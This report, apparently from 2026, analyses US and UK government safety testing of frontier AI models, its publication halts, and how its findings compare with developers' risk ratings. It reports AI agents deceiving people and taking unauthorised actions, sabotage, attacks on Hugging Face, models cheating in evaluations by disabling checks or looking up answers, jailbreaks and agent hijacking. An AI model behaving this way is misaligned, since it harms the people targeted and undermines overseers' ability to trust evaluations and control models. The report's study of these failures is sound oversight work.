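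These findings matter to people who use the models for news or history, but they are irrelevant to whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyber attack. The three assessments from 2026 contain no test of political content and report no search for hidden backdoors, although the mandate covers backdoors.

### Dozens of tests and few public verdicts

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models, including some still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

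Very little of this work is public. The centre's detailed assessments since 2025 mainly cover Chinese models, with two on DeepSeek's, two on Moonshot's and one on Z.ai's. This is partly because the centre can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, whereas American developers choose whether to share their unreleased models and might stop if it published unwelcome results. The Action Plan also directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

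One exception is the GLM-5.2 report, which gives scores for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with some of their safeguards switched off for the capability tests. These scores show that the American models were much better at building cyber attacks than the Chinese one. But the centre used them only for comparison with GLM-5.2 and did not discuss what they implied about the danger from the American models. The Kimi K3 assessment, another exception, gave even less detail. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that it did not name the top American models and reported only their average on ExploitBench, 76.2%.

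In another exception, the company Scale AI published results in October 2026 for about 30 frontier models on private chemistry questions it had written with the centre. FedScoop reports that models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The centre has also published work on methods, including research on how models cheat in tests. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to May 2026 is mostly guidance, agreements and work on methods.

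### When did publication stop, and why?

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the 2 June executive order on voluntary testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. The White House also had it take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

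Two assessments still came out after the order to stop. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July on its cover but cites a share valuation from 17 July, so it must have appeared after the order. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, and the institutes updated it on 12 August. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, since those reports don't expose an American company's unreleased product, or they may have relaxed the halt for a few weeks. The public record doesn't show which.

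In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is true of its assessments of particular models, but not of all its work. On 24 November, the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

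The Journal's anonymous sources gave two reasons why publishing stopped. The formal reason was that publication had to wait for the executive order. The other was a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and were upset that the order seemed to give a new group work that the centre already did. Analysts expected less openness if security agencies took over, because the centre is a civilian body and had been able to share its findings.

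The formal reason for not publishing has become less convincing. By early August the White House had met its deadline for setting up the voluntary testing framework, according to Axios reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Publication had still not resumed three months later. The administration had not said what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, so officials could argue that they were still carrying out the order. But while the delay lasts, readers have no more access to new findings than they would under a permanent ban.

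### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In the same month as the halt, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls limit foreigners' access to a technology, and these required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that Chris Fall, then the centre's director, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks.

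Fall had a larger part in the next step, holding talks with Anthropic's senior executives about restoring access, according to Politico reporting cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that by 27 June Lutnick had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" and allowed companies and agencies to use Mythos. The centre was set up to test questions like whether safeguards work, but its published assessments contain no results on Mythos 5's safeguards, so outsiders can't use them to check Lutnick's judgement.

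OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, which later approved a wider release. Transformer describes the centre's part in this as peripheral too. It also notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may still have found some, because some of its work may be classified and the companies decide what goes into a system card. Officials may also have relied on its results privately.

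On 3 August, five Democratic senators criticised the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" in a letter. They warned that customers who fear losing access to American models may switch to Chinese open-weight ones, which no government can withdraw. The institutes' results make that warning more plausible. Chinese models were only months behind, and in UK AISI's tests a full attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

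### Closer to the White House

The centre lacked the stable leadership it needed to defend its role. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April 2026. The White House had him removed after realising he had worked at Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. However, a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head and still held the post in November.

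The centre is also short of money. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting its annual appropriation and a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer describes UK AISI's funding as almost six times as large. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to The Information, as relayed by CNA. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

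Critics fear that political appointees or the AI companies' interests could shape the results. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to run such work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a matter of national security, an approach that favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions publicly.

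Others think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this argument some support, because the centre was formally independent of the White House and had tested the model in question, but still had little effect on the decision. If its officials worked alongside the president's advisers, the advisers might at least read their results before a decision was made.

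Closeness to political leaders need not stop an institute from publishing. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute published critical findings about named American models throughout the autumn. The US institute's staff moved closer to the White House after the assessments had stopped, so outsiders have no new reports to check for political interference.

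## How do the government findings compare with the developers' own ratings?

The US institute publishes very little about American models, so a developer's own system card is often the only public judgement of how dangerous a new model is. UK AISI has published findings on some of the same models, and they seldom contradict the developer's rating. This offers limited reassurance, because the two usually answer different questions. A developer decides whether a model needs stronger protection, while UK AISI reports what the model did in a test. The judgements are easiest to compare in cyber security, where they agree fairly well. There is little to compare in biology or on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

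### How developers rate their models

Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the frameworks that METR studied for its original report in August 2024 used capability thresholds, which covered dangers such as biological weapons, cyber attacks, and models that copy themselves or do AI research on their own.

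OpenAI calls its system the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model and while it is still developing a "Critical" one.

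Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assigned its 2024 and 2025 models AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which describe the protections a model gets. ASL-2 was the ordinary level. ASL-3 added tighter security for the model's weights and stricter filters against help with weapons of mass destruction. A model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain such a weapon. Anthropic has also described the overall risk from some models in words, such as "low".

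Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and places an alert below each one to give the company time to prepare before a model reaches that level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off one of these alerts in 2025, so its extra protections did not mean Google thought the model had reached the level.

Nobody can convert one company's scale into another's, and the frameworks leave a lot of room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. According to the paper, low scores may be natural in a young field, but there were commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

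### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

Several of the ratings are precautionary, meaning that the developer could not rule out a dangerous capability but had not shown that the model has it. The International AI Safety Report describes decisions made on the same basis in 2025.

Suppose the threshold for a higher risk rating is a rise of 10 percentage points in novices' success rate (all numbers here are invented). A trial finds a rise of 8 points, with a margin of error of 6 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 14. Given this result, a company that waits for proof would keep the lower rating, while a precautionary company would choose the higher one.

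The precautionary company might later lower its rating without any change in the model, simply by running a larger trial. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of volunteers. If the estimate stays at 8 points, the margin has to fall below 2 points to rule out a rise of 10. With *k* times as many volunteers, that requires

6/√*k* < 2, so *k* > 9.

A laboratory trial nine times the size of Active Site's, which had 153 novices, would need nearly 1,400. A precautionary rating can therefore last a long time because nobody has paid for the trial that would settle the matter.

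The rating also changes how a developer can argue for releasing a model. UK AISI has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 it published a template for an "inability" argument, which tries to show that a system lacks offensive cyber skills. In May 2025 it published an example of an argument that safeguards will prevent misuse. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability can no longer rely on the inability argument, so it has to persuade people that its safeguards are good enough. This is harder, given how often UK AISI has defeated such safeguards.

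### The ratings release by release

The table compares each developer's rating with the main government findings on the same model. OpenAI's scale in 2024 also had the levels "Low" and "Medium". GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber security. For Claude Mythos Preview, the table gives Anthropic's decision on access instead of a rating.

| Model | Developer's rating | Published government finding |
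|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (2024) | ASL-2 | Close to older models on many tests; testers routinely got past its safeguards |
| o1 (2024) | "Medium" overall, "Low" for cyber security | Largely level with older models, but better at cryptography |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | ASL-3, as a precaution | None |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | "High" for biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Security flaws that let an attacker take over the agent; nothing on weapons |
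| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | "High" for cyber security, as a precaution | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Access limited to selected organisations | Could attack small, weakly defended networks; continued sabotage in 7% of cases |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Below "Critical" for cyber security | Completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | 17 unauthorised actions in 43 runs |
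| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Below "Critical" for cyber security | Failed Zero Energy every time; two unauthorised actions in 35 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | "Critical" for cyber security | Took over Zero Energy; completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Misalignment risk "low" | None |

"None" means that neither institute has published a separate assessment of the model. The model may still have been tested, since UK AISI pools results from many models without naming them and the US institute keeps most of its results private.

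The developer's rating and the government's finding often concern different dangers. For example, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent for its knowledge of biology, while the published government finding was about attackers taking control of it. Only four of the eleven models have both a rating for a specific danger and a published finding on that same danger. All four are OpenAI models rated for cyber security.

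No Google model appears because neither institute has published a separate assessment of one. That may change, because the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October 2026 that UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### Biology: precautionary ratings and unnamed models

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their protections against biological weapons without having established that they needed to. That December, UK AISI published direct measurements of how well models do at laboratory science, but did not judge whether any model could help someone make a weapon. The two sets of judgements are consistent, since a developer should be cautious about a model that can write feasible protocols. But UK AISI did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether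 those with the highest scores also had the highest ratings from their developers. UK AISI has also tested models against the companies' own thresholds, and those results would be the most useful for this comparison, but it has not published them.

Even with the names, the comparison would be rough. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. UK AISI's trial compared the model with the internet at the time of the trial, which is harder to improve on because search engines now give AI-written answers too. But OpenAI's threshold is much more demanding in another respect, because it concerns creating the weapon, while UK AISI's volunteers only had to write a protocol. The finding that a model multiplied their odds of success by 4.7 supports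 a "High" rating but doesn't establish one.

In their 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that tests of a model's safeguards can't determine its risks on their own, because developers may have other ways to prevent misuse. They added that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective, and that approaches differ between companies and between the United States and the United Kingdom. The two governments would have to agree on a definition of a harmful request before they could give a joint rating.

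Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 judged that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already have good resources, but that it had not crossed the higher threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. No government body has published biology results for Mythos 5, so outsiders have to take both judgements on trust.

A company's judgement that its model falls below a danger threshold needs an outside check more than a judgement that the model is possibly dangerous. A company that rates its model as possibly dangerous has to build filters and will turn away some honest customers, so it has little reason to exaggerate, although a frightening rating can also advertise the model's power. A company that places its model below the threshold avoids those burdens. Governments have published the least evidence on these below-threshold ratings.

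### Cyber security: the closest match

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cyber security in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". Under the April 2025 framework, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

UK AISI's Zero Energy test comes close to that description, because the models had only a broad goal and a protected network to attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and OpenAI had put the same two models on opposite sides of its threshold. UK AISI designed the test itself, so the result is fairly independent support for OpenAI's rating.

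However, this support comes from one simulated network, which had no human defenders and contained a shortcut its builders had not intended, while OpenAI's definition concerns real targets. The result also came three months after the rating. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But when the model launched, the public had no government result on its hacking ability to compare with OpenAI's rating.

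UK AISI's September test found that Astra completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs. This does not check the "Critical" rating, because the rating describes Astra's hacking ability and the test measured what Astra does without permission. A model could be over the "Critical" threshold and never attack without authorisation, or be well under it and try often. The finding is more relevant to whether OpenAI's protections are sufficient, because refusing malicious customers does not restrain a model that misbehaves while working for an honest one.

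Anthropic has relied less on thresholds for cyber attacks. Its policy had no formal cyber threshold in 2025, and in April 2026 the company responded to Mythos Preview's hacking ability by limiting access to selected organisations. That decision was consistent with UK AISI's conclusion that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but a test couldn't confirm or refute it as it could a rating.

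### Misalignment: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September 2026. The change came around the time of the July incident, in which agents in a UK AISI test acted against real people. The dates don't establish that the incident caused the change.

Two details make the link less obvious. UK AISI attributed the unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which is an Opus model. It also published its investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October, a month after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, though Anthropic may have known some of the results earlier.

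A rating like this can also get worse when a model's behaviour gets better. Suppose that an older model starts something harmful in one of every 100,000 sessions and succeeds 1% of the time. A newer model starts half as often, in one of every 200,000 sessions, but is more capable and succeeds 10% of the time. The chances of harm per session (with these invented numbers) are

older model: 1/100,000 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

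newer model: 1/200,000 × 0.1 = 1 in 2 million.

The newer model misbehaves half as often but is five times as dangerous. The risk also depends on how much access people give a model and how well they monitor it, so the move from "very low" to "low" does not by itself mean that Opus 5.5 is worse aligned than Opus 5. Without numbers, readers can't tell how large the increase is.

The government evidence is of little help here. UK AISI's closest published results come from its sabotage tests of older Opus models and Mythos Preview. These tests measure how often a model misbehaves in a particular scenario and do not give an overall risk rating. There is no published test of Opus 5.5.

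OpenAI, by contrast, does attribute some of its recent changes to an incident. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its safeguards and alignment requirements after agents it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on a sandbox to contain a highly capable model. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal model use that involves tools. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

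### How independent are the two sets of judgements?

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on developers' goodwill, and this affects what it can find. For its July cyber tests, the developers let it switch off filters that ordinary customers can't remove. If a developer refused to cooperate, UK AISI could still buy access to the public version, but it would be testing the model and filters together, and only after release.

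A developer that grants access shortly before a launch also limits what testers can conclude. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI called their results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet preliminary because they had limited time with the model and finite resources. They wrote that more of either could have broadened their findings and conclusions.

Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before launching it on 1 September 2026. According to ITPro, this was the first time the company had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing, though similar US bodies did get access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The models reportedly included Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier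 model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. By then Opus 5.5 had been out for at least about two weeks, so if the reports are right, nothing UK AISI found could have delayed the launch. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan said he was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but he conceded that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

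UK AISI published its report on the July incident, which embarrassed Anthropic, a few weeks before the company withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explained that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The Financial Times, as cited by ITPro, reported that British officials saw the decision as part of a wider protectionist shift. There is no public evidence that it was retaliation. Still, an institute that could lose its access has a reason to hesitate before publishing something a developer won't like.

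This doesn't seem to have silenced UK AISI. On 28 September, while its access to new models was in doubt, it published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, and in October it followed with an investigation highly critical of Mythos 5. It is harder to judge what the institutes leave out, because nobody outside them can count the results they decided not to publish.

The developers also publish some of the government's findings. Much of what the public knows about UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's system card. OpenAI chose which results to include and how to describe them, though it did include some unflattering ones, such as the universal jailbreaks that the institute found in every round. When a system card cites a government test to support a rating, the card and the test are not two separate opinions.

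In October 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that government testers can use national security information in their evaluations. A company may know its model better than anyone, but it has no access to secret intelligence about who might misuse it. This is a good argument for government assessments, although the published ones contain little about attackers, so the benefit is hard to see in them.

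### The faults that access has revealed

Supporters of the current arrangement reply that cooperation makes the models safer, even if it makes the testers less independent. When the Frontier AI Trends Report came out, Computer Weekly quoted Narayan describing the institute's work with developers as a way to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

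In the best-documented example, GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked before the launch to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. A tester with access only to the public version would have found the same weaknesses at about the time criminals could start using them.

The flaws in ChatGPT agent are another example, though a less clear-cut one. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in 2025 so that CAISI could learn how the system worked. CAISI then found two security flaws in the released version. An attacker who combined them with agent hijacking could take over the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. The public had been exposed to them for a while, but the early access probably helped CAISI find them sooner.

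These are strong arguments for giving governments access, but a weaker defence of the developers' ratings. A tester can check a fix by repeating the attack, but no single test can check whether a developer was right to rate a model's overall risk as "low".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should depend less on early access to new models. They suggest it help build up private testing firms in Britain, which the national accreditation body could then certify. UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, already makes it cheaper for new firms to start, and testers in several countries use it. More testers would make it harder for one government to block every outside assessment. But private firms have no more power than UK AISI to demand access to a model, so this would not solve the access problem by itself.

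### What UK AISI wants developers to do

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, describes the practices and controls AISI thinks developers most urgently need. In a speech on 22 September, the British prime minister had promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

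AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their models, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. This is a problem for ratings and pre-release tests, because a rating published with a finished model can't protect against something the model does in training. AISI wants to develop best practice with the companies rather than impose requirements, and this could later form the basis of formal technical standards.

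Monitoring is one area where it wants better practice. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from December, discusses "monitorability", which is how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many of the monitoring techniques are new, and nobody yet understands their limits well. Some of the most useful could stop working as AI develops.

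UK AISI learned some of this from its own mistakes. Before resuming its riskiest tests, it tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It now assumes that a capable model may act beyond its instructions and limits in advance what such a model could do.

Four days after UK AISI's statement, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the main ones:

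- Give an agent only the access it needs, on computers that the developer uses once and then discards, and let it reach only approved parts of the network.
- Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and be able to stop them quickly.
- Watch for ways an agent could keep itself running, such as copying a model's weights.
- Assess the risks before each training run or test, and start only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied.
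- Hold drills and use independent outside auditors.

The article calls the American document the first government effort of its kind, but this is true only on a narrow definition because UK AISI had addressed much the same problem earlier that week.

The American agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. An action doesn't count if an outside adversary tricked the agent into it with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat it as instructed. The definition fits most of what the Mythos 5 agent did in July, because nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It is less clear how the definition applies to the agents that found and used accounts and instructions another agent had left online, because whether they were "instructed" depends on whether the earlier agent counts as an adversary.

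OpenAI has gone further than either government in one respect. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, and admits that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. If developers showed these documents to government testers, the testers could examine the reasoning behind a rating as well as the finished model. The documents would also have to state what evidence would prove the rating wrong, which can't be learned from a one-word rating such as "low".

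## How confident are the assessors, and how has their confidence changed?

Developers and government testers both rely on tests, so the quality of the tests limits how sure either can be. Between 2024 and 2026, government testers became more confident that leading models have dangerous abilities, but less confident that failing a test means a model lacks the ability. They have said much less about how likely real harm is. The models improved over this period, and the testers also found serious weaknesses in their own methods. Tests run with small computing budgets miss abilities, models cheat, some models recognise that they are being tested, and the best ones now complete the hardest tasks in some test suites.

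### Why a success is better evidence than a failure

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task. A failure may mean that the model can't do it, or that it ran out of tokens, refused, had a faulty tool or needed better instructions.

An invented example gives an idea of the difference. A tester thinks it equally likely that a model has a certain ability or lacks it. A model with the ability passes the test 60% of the time, because something often goes wrong. A model without it passes 2% of the time, by luck or through a shortcut nobody noticed. The chance that the model has the ability is then

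after a pass: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.02) ≈ 97%

after a failure: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.98) ≈ 29%.

Passing the test shows almost conclusively that the model is capable, but a tester who declared it incapable after a failure would be wrong almost three times in ten. Neither result establishes how likely harm is.

### What the assessors said between 2024 and 2026

In their joint reports of late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI called their findings "preliminary in nature". They had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a limited period of access, and they expected real users to find ways to improve its performance and get past its safeguards more thoroughly. They had also spent much less on the tasks than a human expert would have cost. They could be fairly confident about what the models had done but less confident about what the models could not do, especially for o1, whose early version was bad at using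 tools. They gave no opinion on how likely harm was.

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was much surer of what models could do. Its Trends Report states without qualification that models outperform experts with doctorates at several kinds of laboratory question. But AISI had become less confident that its tests showed the most that models could do. It warned, "We may be underestimating the ceiling of capabilities", because of limits on fine-tuning, computing power and agent software. It also remained unsure how well test results would carry over to the real world.

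In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded its estimates of how fast cyber abilities were growing. It said it was "too early to tell" whether future models would keep up the faster pace. AISI was more confident than before about what existing models could do, because these two had solved nearly all of its longest tasks, but it could no longer put an upper limit on their abilities. It also warned of harm slightly more strongly than before, describing "a growing potential" for cyber abilities to become tangible risks that British organisations would have to deal with in the coming months.

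The August 2026 report on the July incident, in which agents acted against real people, made it clear that a model could sustain an attempt to deceive people without being told to. It also made it less safe to assume that models would avoid such behaviour unasked. The testers had not told the agents to avoid it, because with earlier models it had not been clear that this was necessary. AISI wrote that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other contexts, so it did not estimate the likelihood of harm. It said such behaviour could become more common as models become more capable and accessible.

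The growing list of caveats does not mean that the tests got worse, because testers in 2024 also limited how long a model could work on a task, though the limit probably mattered less then. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, many earlier models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. For those models, a larger budget mostly made the test more expensive. A 2024 model's failure was therefore probably better evidence of inability than a 2026 model's failure under the same limit.

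### How much does the computing budget matter?

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use in each attempt. For the March 2026 study, UK AISI and Irregular raised the caps on some of their cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings. A rise of that size could take a model over a developer's capability threshold even though the model itself has not changed.

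A small token budget affects the longest tasks most. In a post from around the start of July 2026, AISI reported that an agent needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that would take a skilled person twice as long. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, until the testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens.

At the current frontier, increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimated time horizon for cyber tasks from about two hours to 14. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. Unless the institute had since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. The increase is easier to trust because the institute found the same pattern in individual models. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

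Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

The effect varies greatly by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives average gains for six models on five benchmarks outside cyber security.

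| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

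The estimates of the two large gains are imprecise. The gains varied between models by almost as much as the average gain, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. Larger budgets helped little on the software benchmarks because the usual budgets there were already large. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. If so, tests with a small token budget underestimate a model's hacking ability more than its ability to answer biology questions. All ten models AISI tested on short cyber tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even those scores are lower bounds.

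A generous test can also make a model look too capable. In the experiments behind the table, models could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A hacker gets similar feedback by seeing whether an attack works. A novice in a laboratory may have no way to tell which of several plausible answers is right, so a score obtained this way would overstate how much the model could help them.

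### Cheating

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the opposite effect to that of a small budget. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action to reach a goal by a shortcut or other unintended route. A model can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive anyone.

The institute wrote that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations, but its published figures cover only five models on cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These are lower bounds, since the automated monitor that read the records may have missed some cases. More capable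 models did not cheat more often, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models.

These percentages count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so they should not be subtracted from AISI's published scores. AISI says its staff review transcripts, the records of what a model did, for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheating, though its reviewers could have missed some.

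CAISI had published similar research in late 2025. Two of its researchers, Hamin and Edelman, searched old transcripts for runs in which a model had succeeded by cheating. On Cybench, models looked up answers on the internet in at least 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, they looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of runs and disabled the checks on their work in 0.2%.

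The highest rate, 4.8%, was on an internal test in which the model had to exploit a known software flaw. Some models crashed the target server instead, which is a real attack but doesn't demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure. The American rates are lower than the British ones partly because they leave out failed attempts and cover older models.

How testers score runs in which a model cheats can change a result considerably. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, succeeds by cheating in 12 and fails in 48.

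| How testers treat the 12 runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 52/100 | 52% |
| As failures | 40/100 | 40% |
| Not at all | 40/88 | 45% |

Without the shortcuts, the model would have succeeded in 40 to 52 of the 100 runs. Counting the 12 runs in which it cheated as successes therefore tends to overstate its ability, and counting them as failures tends to understate it. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well in those runs as in the other 88. That assumption is too generous if models cheat mainly when they are stuck, in which case 40% is closest to the truth.

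Undetected cheating also makes a success less convincing. In the earlier example, a model without the ability passed 2% of the time. If cheating raised that to 20%, the chance that a model which passed really had the ability would fall from 97% to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

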